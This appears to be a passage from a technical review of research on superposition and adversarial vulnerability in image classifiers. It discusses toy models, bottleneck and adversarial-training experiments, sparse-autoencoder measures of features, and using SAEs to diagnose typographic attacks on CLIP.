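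In that plane, the directions for 5s lay between those for 3s and those for 0s. Wilkinson and Anley added together the pictures that most strongly activate one "3" feature and one "0" feature. The direct branch leaned towards 3 with low confidence, while the compressed branch confidently classified the combined picture as a 5. This shows that compression alone can turn a combination of two features into a third. However, the picture is visibly a jumble of two digits rather than a slightly changed photograph, and Wilkinson and Anley don't claim that the method explains ordinary attacks.

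### Why attacks transfer between networks

The formula for the best attack depends only on dot products between directions. Rotating or reflecting all the directions together leaves these dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only in this way have identical best attacks, even though their individual activations look unrelated.

Networks that arrange the same classes differently can have no attacks in common. Suppose a second four-class network swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4. It stores both the clean input and the attacked input as (0.5, 0.4), because the changes to classes 3 and 4 now cancel the changes to classes 1 and 2. The attack that defeated the first network therefore has no effect on the second.

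Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features. They trained networks with seven classes in two dimensions on three versions of the task. Attacks transferred from one network to another 5% of the time when all the inputs varied independently, 33% when classes came in pairs that were active together, and 98% when the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), gives 18%, 32% and 94%. The order is the same in both versions, but the lowest figure evidently depends on details of the experiment.

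Transfer also rose with correlation in the replication, but the results cast doubt on the explanation given by Stevinson and colleagues, that features that are often active together move apart to avoid interfering with each other. Paired features stayed nearly perpendicular only when there was enough room. In a tight bottleneck, they moved closer until each pair shared roughly one direction. Elhage and colleagues had seen correlated features end up side by side when they could not be perpendicular. Correlation can produce a shared arrangement in either case, so the account of transfer still holds, but avoiding interference is only part of the reason for the arrangement.

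For image classifiers, the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and found similar patterns of overlap between classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between runs. Cats and dogs, for instance, lay relatively close together. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of images, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were almost equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The shared arrangement therefore seems to come from classes that the networks do not distinguish reliably. If attacks also transfer between highly accurate networks of this kind, the arrangement of the last layer can't be the reason. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) reports related behaviour in language models, where interference patterns shared by two small models also predict how larger ones respond to interventions.

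### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues placed their bottleneck just before the final layer, whose weights give the class directions. They trained a ResNet-50, an MLP-Mixer, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

The theory predicts that an attack from one class to another will also disturb unrelated classes in a particular pattern. For an attack from class s to class t, the predicted effect on a class c is

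r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

which requires only the final layer's weights. The measured effect is

a_c = ∇ₓz_c · δ

where z_c is the logit for class c and ∇ₓz_c is its gradient with respect to the pixels. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised "ship" and lowered "horse". The researchers computed the correlation between the two lists for each successful attack. They left out the source and target classes, which would have agreed automatically. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255, the results were:

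| Width of bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes, transformer | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation, transformer | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy, transformer | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Correlation, ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 96.6% | 96.3% | 97.2% |

The overlap between classes predicts the attack better in a narrow layer than in a wide one. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The transformer lost 30 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the narrowest bottleneck, so its result might have come from damage to the classifier. But the ResNet-50 showed the same trend while losing less than three points, so the trend doesn't require a badly damaged classifier.

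A more serious problem is that some correlation would appear for any successful attack. Every logit is the dot product of w_c with the stored vector, so the measured effects depend on which direction the attack moves that vector. In two dimensions, that direction is a single angle. If the classes were evenly spaced around a circle, and an attack moved the stored vector in a random direction within the half of the plane that favours the target over the source, the average correlation would still be about 0.64. In ten dimensions with little overlap, the predicted effects on unrelated classes are close to zero, so there is little pattern for an attack to match.

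Part of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 therefore comes from the measure itself, much as the stricter baseline in the synthetic task fell from 0.64 to 0.21. The measured 0.89 is well above 0.64, so the baseline does not account for the whole result. But to show how much of the trend is specific to PGD, an image experiment needs the same baseline, taken from random perturbations that succeed.

### A bottleneck that weight decay creates

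Most classifiers have no such narrow layer, and a ResNet-50 has more than enough dimensions to give each ImageNet class its own perpendicular direction. Stevinson and colleagues argue, however, that a network can use far fewer dimensions than it has. They trained transformers without a bottleneck on CIFAR-10, increased the weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), and counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the last layer's 384 activations.

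| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions in use | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Stronger weight decay therefore had much the same effect as a narrower layer, which makes the bottleneck less artificial. However, with ten dimensions in use under weight decay, the correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.16 for an explicit ten-dimensional bottleneck, so something other than the number of dimensions also affects it.

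Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may unintentionally create vulnerabilities. The table doesn't establish this, because it describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how many succeed. Its first column also limits the claim, because at a weight decay of 0.1, which they used in their other image experiments, overlap between classes predicts almost nothing about the attack.

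### From "suffices" to "explains"

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition "suffices to create adversarial vulnerability", and the synthetic task supports that claim. When the task's inputs vary independently, every input is real evidence for one class and none is a faint pattern, yet compression alone makes the network easy to fool. Whether an attacker can exploit a given input depends on how the network arranges its features. This counts against treating fragility purely as a property of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues tend to do in their theory.

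The most informative evidence on whether superposition explains the fragility of ordinary image classifiers comes from a control experiment in the paper's appendix. To separate the effect of overlap between features from that of reduced capacity, the researchers measured the CIFAR-10 transformer's accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under a PGD attack at 2/255. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

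| Width of bottleneck | Clean images | Corrupted images | Under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

Accuracy on corrupted images followed accuracy on clean images, but accuracy under attack barely changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity, which they consider consistent with their mechanism.

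The same figures are evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause of errors under attack. If overlap caused most of these errors, removing most of it should have prevented many of them. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap by about four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. The network with the most overlap also kept a slightly larger share of its correct classifications when attacked.

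The synthetic task had the opposite result because its network can represent the true answer exactly. Once the directions are perpendicular, the network's scores match the sums that define the classes, so it cannot give a wrong answer. In the vision network, a photograph passes through a dozen nonlinear layers before it reaches the bottleneck. Those layers can turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the stored vector, and perpendicular class directions do not undo that change.

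This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's evidence that robustness on small images depends heavily on the early layers. It also fits Stevinson and colleagues' own point that an attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change. That weakness may involve overlapping classes in the narrow networks, but it must mostly be something else in the wide ones.

Superposition in earlier layers could still be a cause of the network's adversarial blind spots. Those layers have to represent textures, parts and shapes, and there may be far more of these features than dimensions. A bottleneck before the final layer can't test this, because researchers don't know the features' directions and can't set how much they overlap. Finding the directions requires a method such as a sparse autoencoder.

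### Low rank and feature compression

Compression could also harm a network in ways that have nothing to do with how its features are arranged. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that it concentrates a layer's strength in a few directions, which then amplify whatever an attacker sends along them. Two of the paper's authors, Barsbey and Birdal, also worked on the superposition study. In the simplest case, a weight matrix W spreads its strength evenly over r directions and ignores the rest. The most it can stretch any input is then

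‖W‖₂ = ‖W‖_F / √r

where ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the total size of the weights. Halving r while the total stays the same raises the greatest stretch by about 41%. Barsbey and colleagues prove an upper bound for less even cases. In their experiments, compressible networks were easier to attack, and adversarial training did not remove the difference.

The four-class example fits this account as well as it fits superposition. The total size of the encoder's weights is 2 in both versions, but the greatest stretch is 1 in the four-dimensional version and 1.41 in the two-dimensional one. The network with classes 3 and 4 swapped distinguishes the two accounts, because it has the same rank and greatest stretch as the first network, but the first network's attack has no effect on it. Stevinson and colleagues give a similar example with three classes and conclude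 that rank limits where attacks can act, while the arrangement of the features determines which attacks work. Their argument is sound for the direction of an attack, but it leaves open whether the amplification or the arrangement does more to determine how small a successful attack can be.

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute this fragility to what the classifier ignores. The idea goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), which pointed out that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. Gao and colleagues compare a network with the best possible classifier on a simple problem with d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label. The network must output 1 for the right label and 0 for the others.

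In a linear network, the score for one point must be zero at the other d − 1 points. Those points take up all but one of the directions, so the score can depend only on the one that is left. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical point has a length of about 55, of which only about 1 lies along that direction. An attacker can therefore change the label with a perturbation whose size doesn't grow with d. A classifier that picked the nearest point would withstand perturbations of about √(2d)/2, or 39. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to some nonlinear networks and conclude that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best achievable. The faint feature that such a network relies on is what remains of a robust feature after the network has discarded the rest.

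Both accounts attribute a network's fragility to compression. According to Gao and colleagues, a fragile network uses too few of the available features, so using more should help, whereas in the superposition account it stores too many for the space it has, so storing fewer should help. Evidence from adversarial training in toy models favours the superposition account. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks drop more features than ordinary ones, and that the dropped features are those with more interference.

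## Whether robust training reduces superposition

The bottleneck experiment varied the overlap between class directions and measured the effect on robustness. Other researchers have instead made networks robust and then measured the overlap. If interference between features causes adversarial errors, adversarial training should reduce the overlap that produces the interference. This test is easier to run on real networks because adversarial training is a standard procedure.

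The prediction depends on interference causing a large share of the errors that adversarial training corrects, and on the training correcting them by reducing the overlap. The training might instead rearrange the overlapping directions so that they do less harm, or make the early layers less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Testing the prediction also requires measuring superposition in a network whose features are unknown.

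Even if superposition fell, this would not prove that superposition had caused the errors. Adversarial training might discard features because an attacker can easily manipulate them, and the remaining features would overlap less because there were fewer of them.

### Two interventions on a toy network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on a version of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. It compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then rebuilds them:

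h = Wx and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. A feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, and a feature that it drops has a length near 0, so the sum of the squared weights, ‖W‖_F², is roughly the number of features represented. Dividing by the 20 dimensions gives the number of features per dimension. A network that represents 60 features scores 3, and any score above 1 means superposition. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of features instead, which would not give this quantity.)

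A higher score should help an attacker by letting the same perturbation budget shift a feature's reading further. If all 100 directions have length 1 and spread evenly through the 20 dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can then shift that feature's reading by up to ε√5, or about 2.24ε, before the ReLU. The maximum shift is about 1.73ε with 60 features and ε with 20 perpendicular ones.

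For the first intervention, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on inputs that ranged from dense, with every feature always active, to sparse, with each feature active 10% of the time. Sparser inputs led to more superposition. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input, after adding a little noise to avoid gradient masking. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension. The correlation was about 0.99 when they calculated the attack from the weights, using the method of Elhage and colleagues.

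Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, even though those networks held about two features per dimension. This is probably because the interference within a pair is negative, so the ReLU removes much of it. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

This experiment has the same weakness as the original, because sparser features also change the inputs the attack operates on. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against their result, because when fewer features are active, fewer ReLUs are open and an attack has fewer routes to the output.

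The second intervention changed the training and kept the inputs the same. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks for 150,000 steps on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In one pair examined closely, directions overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features, while an attack on the robust network activated few more features than a clean input did.

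Gorton and Lewis explain this informally. Ordinary training keeps interference low on average, which is enough when features seldom occur together. Adversarial training has to keep it low even when an attacker activates the most harmful combination of features.

They describe the two experiments as showing causation in both directions, but the second can't show that robustness itself reduces superposition. Adversarial training could make a network robust and reduce its superposition through separate mechanisms. The robust networks were also often more robust than would be expected from their superposition score, which suggests that at least part of their robustness came from something the score doesn't measure.

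### The features that robust training drops

Elimadi set out one such route in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same kind of toy network but deciding in advance which features were robust. Of the 100 features, Elimadi multiplied 30 by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. "Non-robust" here means faint, which only approximates the distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew, because the network reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict.

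The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of sparsity that Elimadi tested. The ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and therefore less superposition. If so, the fall in superposition may be a by-product of becoming robust.

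Elimadi also attributes the dropped features partly to interference, since their directions interfered more with the others. That evidence is shaky because the paper counts a feature as dropped when its direction has a length below 0.01, and the orientation of such a short direction may mean very little.

The size of the attack budget may be a simpler explanation for why the network dropped the faint features. The budget was 10% of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings, whereas a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could erase any one of them, or create it from nothing, and still have most of the budget left. The training loss compares the output with the original input, so a network that accurately reproduced the altered value would be penalized. Training could therefore favor ignoring faint inputs even if each had its own dimension. Repeating the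 experiment with 100 hidden units instead of 20 would show whether overlap contributes to the result.

The robust network also used superposition, because the 30 features it kept cannot all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions. They could fit as 15 opposite pairs, and they did tend to oppose one another. The effect of adversarial training also depends on sparsity. Elimadi chose sparsity levels at which it had consistently removed more features in an earlier test where all features were equally strong. When features were zero at least 98% of the time, both kinds of network represented every feature.

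### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers usually estimate the feature directions of a real network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer, while the original network stays as it was. For a layer with N activations, written as the vector x, the encoder computes a longer list of D numbers:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

The decoder then rebuilds x from a dictionary of D learned directions:

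x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few. Without this penalty, an SAE with more entries than the layer has dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly in countless ways, and its directions would reveal nothing about the network.

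The four directions in the four-class example from the discussion of interference, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), can serve as a small dictionary. Suppose the layer's activations are (0.6, −0.3), and the encoder uses the same four directions with no offset. The dot products are 0.6, −0.3, −0.6 and 0.3, and the ReLU turns them into 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.3. The decoder returns 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, −1) = (0.6, −0.3). This matches the activations exactly, so the loss comes entirely from the second term. With λ = 0.05, it is 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.045.

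A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest entries. With k = 1, it would keep the 0.6 and return (0.6, 0), for a squared error of 0.09. In a convolutional layer, each image position supplies one activation vector, with one number per channel.

### Robust ResNets are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on publicly released ResNet18 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and the others trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Each SAE had a dictionary eight times as long as the layer's activation vector. (The paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50. A standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512.) The SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether limited to 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries at a time. The researchers had rescaled every network's activations in the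 same way, so a difference in overall size doesn't explain the result.

Gorton and Lewis infer from the SAE's lower error on the robust networks that these networks have less superposition. With more superposition, a dictionary of fixed length would have more features to cover, more of them would be active at once, and their directions would be packed more closely and harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis write that only some other change that lowers the error could undermine this inference, and that they have no hypothesis for what it could be.

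One of at least two candidates is the number of features active at the same time. Two networks could both have perpendicular features, and so no superposition, while a typical image activates 40 features equally strongly in one and 32 in the other. An SAE with k = 32 would have to leave out eight of the first network's features, which account for 20% of the activation vector's squared length, but it could reconstruct the second network's activations perfectly. A network that learned to ignore fine detail could have fewer active features for this reason.

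The other candidate is the number of dimensions in use. If a layer's activations vary in only 32 dimensions, a TopK SAE can reconstruct all of them with 32 entries, using one positive and one negative direction for each dimension, however many features share those dimensions. The error could therefore be zero even in a network with heavy superposition. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions their transformers used, and adversarial training might do the same. Reconstruction error measures how compactly an SAE can describe the activations, which depends on more than superposition.

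### More active features under attack

An attack that works through interference should activate many features slightly, so Gorton and Lewis also counted the active SAE entries on clean and attacked images. This requires SAEs whose number of active entries can vary, which rules out the TopK kind. They used 100,000 images for each condition:

| Stage | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | PGD relative to clean |
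|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 | 1.1 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 | 1.2 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 | 1.4 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 | 2.8 |

In the last stage, PGD raised the count from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that an iterative attack builds up interference from layer to layer, because the features it disturbs in one layer are inputs to the next.

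The increase could also arise because an SAE trained on ordinary activations may need many entries to describe an unusual one, whatever made it unusual. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked images formed almost separate clusters in the last block of an ordinary ResNet-50, so unusual activations are likely at that depth. If interference were the general cause of adversarial errors, images that fooled the network after the one-step attack should also activate many extra features, but that attack raised the count in the last stage by only 2%. A fair test would count entries separately for successful and failed attacks, and compare PGD with random changes that move the activations equally far.

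Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't alter superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. The bottleneck experiment did this for the last layer, and removing most of the overlap between classes there barely improved robustness. Overlap in earlier layers might matter more, but this is the only direct evidence from a real classifier, and it doesn't support the idea that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability.

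Gorton and Lewis support that idea partly by listing six known facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain. For example, perturbations would look like noise because they activate many features that have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. A network trained on mislabelled attacked images would still learn something about clean photographs because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features. Adversarial training would hurt performance because superposition lets a network behave like a larger one, so reducing it takes capacity away. Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with mislabelled images equally well without superposition. The claim about capacity is more useful because it also predicts that the effect of robust training should depend on the network's capacity.

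### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, examined networks of many sizes and replaced reconstruction error with a count. They run a large set of inputs through a layer and its SAE, add up how strongly each dictionary entry was active, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

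H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_D ln p_D) and F = e^H

If three entries have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is

0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.04

and F is e^1.04, or 2.83. Three equal shares would give exactly 3, and shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would give 1.48. Rarely used entries thus count for little. In one layer of a small language model, 21,000 SAE entries were active at some point, but the number of effective features was 5,600.

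The measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a ratio above 1 means that features must overlap. In a layer of two neurons, the example gives 2.83/2, or about 1.41.

This interpretation is too literal. Three features that can vary independently need three perpendicular directions to avoid interference, not 2.83. The formula also contains no angles, so F would be 2.83 whether the three features in a three-neuron layer were perpendicular or close together. F measures how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the SAE's dictionary, which is related to overlap only when the layer has too few dimensions to keep its features perpendicular.

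The researchers checked the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values calculated from SAE activations had a correlation of 0.94 with those calculated from the true weights. But in a layer of five neurons, representing more features necessarily means more overlap, so the check doesn't show how well the measure tracks overlap in a layer that has room to represent more features without it.

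The count also depends on the SAE. On a synthetic task with a weak penalty (λ = 0.01), the count kept rising with dictionary size because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones, but with a penalty of 0.1 it levelled off. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings and not treating the count as an absolute number.

Both SAE measures assume that a feature is a direction whose strength can vary without changing its meaning. In a counterexample from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how large a multiple of it was added. An SAE would treat all four as different strengths of the same feature. It is unknown whether vision networks contain many such directions, but neither measure would reveal them.

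### Why the effect depends on the task

Bereska and colleagues used PGD to adversarially train fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied task difficulty by using two, three, five or ten classes, and network capacity by changing layer width. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, the number of effective features should have fallen in every setting.

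Adversarial training reduced the number of features in some networks and increased it in others. With two classes, it as much as doubled the count. With ten classes, the count fell by up to 60%, especially in the early layers. The falls were larger on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, which is easier. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. Single-layer networks with eight units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes.

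In the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust training cut the number of effective features by up to half in the early layers, changed it little in the middle layers, and increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers. In a network a quarter as wide, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by how much capacity the task requires relative to how much the network has. A network with an easy task and spare capacity can add features that help defend it. For instance, it might back up a fragile cue with several sturdier ones, so that an attacker has to alter all of them. A network that already needs all its capacity has to give up some features instead, and the fragile ones are the obvious candidates, as in Elimadi's toy network.

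The explanation fits the main trends, but Bereska and colleagues did not identify the added features or show that they help the network resist attacks. Some results also don't fit it. With three classes, mild adversarial training raised the number of effective features, but stronger training lowered it. Some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The fitted trends also pool measurements from clean and attacked images, and the attacks get stronger as the training budget increases. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD alone can nearly triple the number of active entries in a layer, so some of the apparent gain could come from the attacked images rather than the training. Bereska and colleagues report that the gap between clean and attacked counts ranged from negligible to large.

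The researchers conclude that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features, but more features do not always mean more overlap. If a layer of 512 neurons went from 100 effective features to 200, F/N would rise from 0.20 to 0.39, but by the researchers' own definition the layer would have no superposition before or after. The strongest evidence against the hypothesis would be layers in which F was already well above N and rose further as the network became robust. Most of the reported comparisons are ratios to the ordinary network's feature count, which do not distinguish these layers from ones where F stayed below N.

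The findings may also be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. That is a hard task for a ResNet18, so one would expect robust training to remove features. However, the two groups used different measures as well as different tasks. Applying both measures to the same networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in measures.

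### Are the features single neurons?

The argument so far assumes that vision networks contain a good deal of superposition. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire, as Gorton and Lewis did when they wrote their paper, and helped find the example that introduced the idea of superposition. In that example, a car feature in InceptionV1, an early ImageNet network, appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read. Cammarata re-examined the example and found that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

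Another well-known neuron in the network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America (2026). Other researchers are sharply sceptical, according to the same article, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch.

In the essay's most relevant experiment, Cammarata added later architectural improvements, designed to help deep layers learn, to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After the changes, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. In the toy networks, by contrast,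 a shortage of dimensions leads to superposition whenever features are sparse enough.

The other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in one model have one main job, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted as separate poles. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Lewis, reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised another model's loss by only 2.9%. It also acknowledges that some neurons have several unrelated functions. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In one family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token (a piece of text) rose from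 about 14,000 to 286,000.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic), Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, the superposition account loses some of its original support, because a channel that responds to cats and cars need not be storing two unrelated features. In a layer where every feature had its own neuron, the feature directions would be the axes of activation space, which are perpendicular, so the features would not interfere with each other. Adversarial training would have no overlap to reduce in that layer, and a change in SAE reconstruction error would have to come from something else.

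A layer with perpendicular features could still be easy to attack. A small change to the image can alter many of those features slightly, and the next layer's weights can add up these changes, just as the first layer's weights can add up changes in pixels.

The evidence from language models also doesn't rule out interference under attack. Superposition works in toy networks because features that share dimensions are seldom active together, so on ordinary text a neuron should only rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. An attacker, however, looks for the rare inputs where this happens. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues could remove with little effect may also give an attacker a route, since a perturbation budget allows many small changes. An experimenter could test this by setting the same kind of weak activations to zero in a vision network under attack and searching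 for adversarial examples again.

A network may also have superposition in one part but not another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers compress features in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, but not in the neurons that read from it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, similarly argue that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through this narrower space, where unrelated features could still affect one another. ResNet stages also pass on running sums, and Gorton and Lewis trained their SAEs on those stages' outputs. Findings about neurons inside a transformer's layers therefore don't contradict their measurements.

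Comparing the two versions of InceptionV1 is a more direct test, because they have the same size and training data but differ greatly in how many of their neurons a person can interpret. If the improved version is as easy to attack as the original, neurons that mix features in the last layer cannot be the main reason for the original's errors. If it is harder to attack, that would fit the superposition account, although the architectural changes might have improved robustness in some other way.

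## Sparse autoencoders as a diagnostic tool for vision models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help diagnose an error even if researchers never settle whether features are neurons or directions. If suppressing one dictionary entry restores the correct answer, that entry's direction matters to the error, whatever else the layer contains. In this work, a feature is usually a dictionary entry, but some of the best results concern larger parts of the network.

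### From two runs to a suspect entry

The method resembles Coppola and Lee's channel swapping, with dictionary entries in place of channels:

1. Run the clean image and the altered one through the network, and save the activations of one layer, x and x′.
2. Encode both with the SAE, and list the entries whose strengths differ.
3. Estimate how much each difference changed the output.
4. In the attacked run, set the entries with the largest estimated effects to zero or to their clean values, and see whether the right answer returns.
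5. Do the same with randomly chosen entries, and suppress the suspect entries on clean images to see what else they affect.

Step 3 uses the gradient of the margin m, the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. If entry i has direction dᵢ and its strength goes from zᵢ to z′ᵢ, its estimated effect is

(z′ᵢ − zᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∇ₓm)

This step is needed because the list from step 2 can be very long. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found 300 to 700 active entries at each image patch in CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in one space. The version of CLIP they used divides a picture into 49 patches, so one layer gives roughly 15,000 to 34,000 active readings per picture.

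An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the part it misses can also carry an attack. In this invented example, the margin is +1.5 on the clean image:

| | Clean strength | Attacked strength | Effect on margin per unit | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2.0 | 1.8 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Stripes | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Glare | 0.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Part the SAE misses | | | | −0.4 |

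The attack lowers the margin from +1.5 to −0.7. The "stripes" entry changes most, but restoring it raises the margin only to −0.1, so the classification is still wrong. Restoring "glare" raises the margin to +0.3. Restoring all three entries raises it only to +1.1, because the rest of the damage is outside the dictionary.

Reading the entries leaves the network as it was. Splicing the SAE in, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the original activations, creates a different network. Suppose the missing part contributes +0.3 to the margin on the clean image and −0.1 on the attacked one. Splicing then changes the two margins to +1.2 and −0.6 before anyone has suppressed an entry. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, avoid this by keeping the original activations and adding only the change they want:

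x_new = x + (γ − 1) zᵢ dᵢ

Setting γ = 1 leaves the network unchanged, and setting γ = 0 removes the entry's contribution. Both settings keep the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### Writing that overrides the picture

The clearest diagnoses are of typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object or a photograph. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. If the picture shows a cat with "goose" written across it, CLIP may answer "goose". A person would still say "cat", so this is an adversarial example, but the change is visible and isn't limited to a small perturbation budget. Researchers therefore know what kind of feature to look for, which they don't with an invisible perturbation.

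Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP and suppressed entries that responded to pictures of writing. They report that this was a better defence than any earlier method, and that suppression worked best in the middle layers. Of 12,000 entries they tested in one late layer, 1,322 clearly changed the phrases that CLIP matched to a picture, and about 100 could push nearly all the probability onto one concept. Many of the others had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds of concepts. An entry that changes under attack may therefore be useless for correcting the answer.

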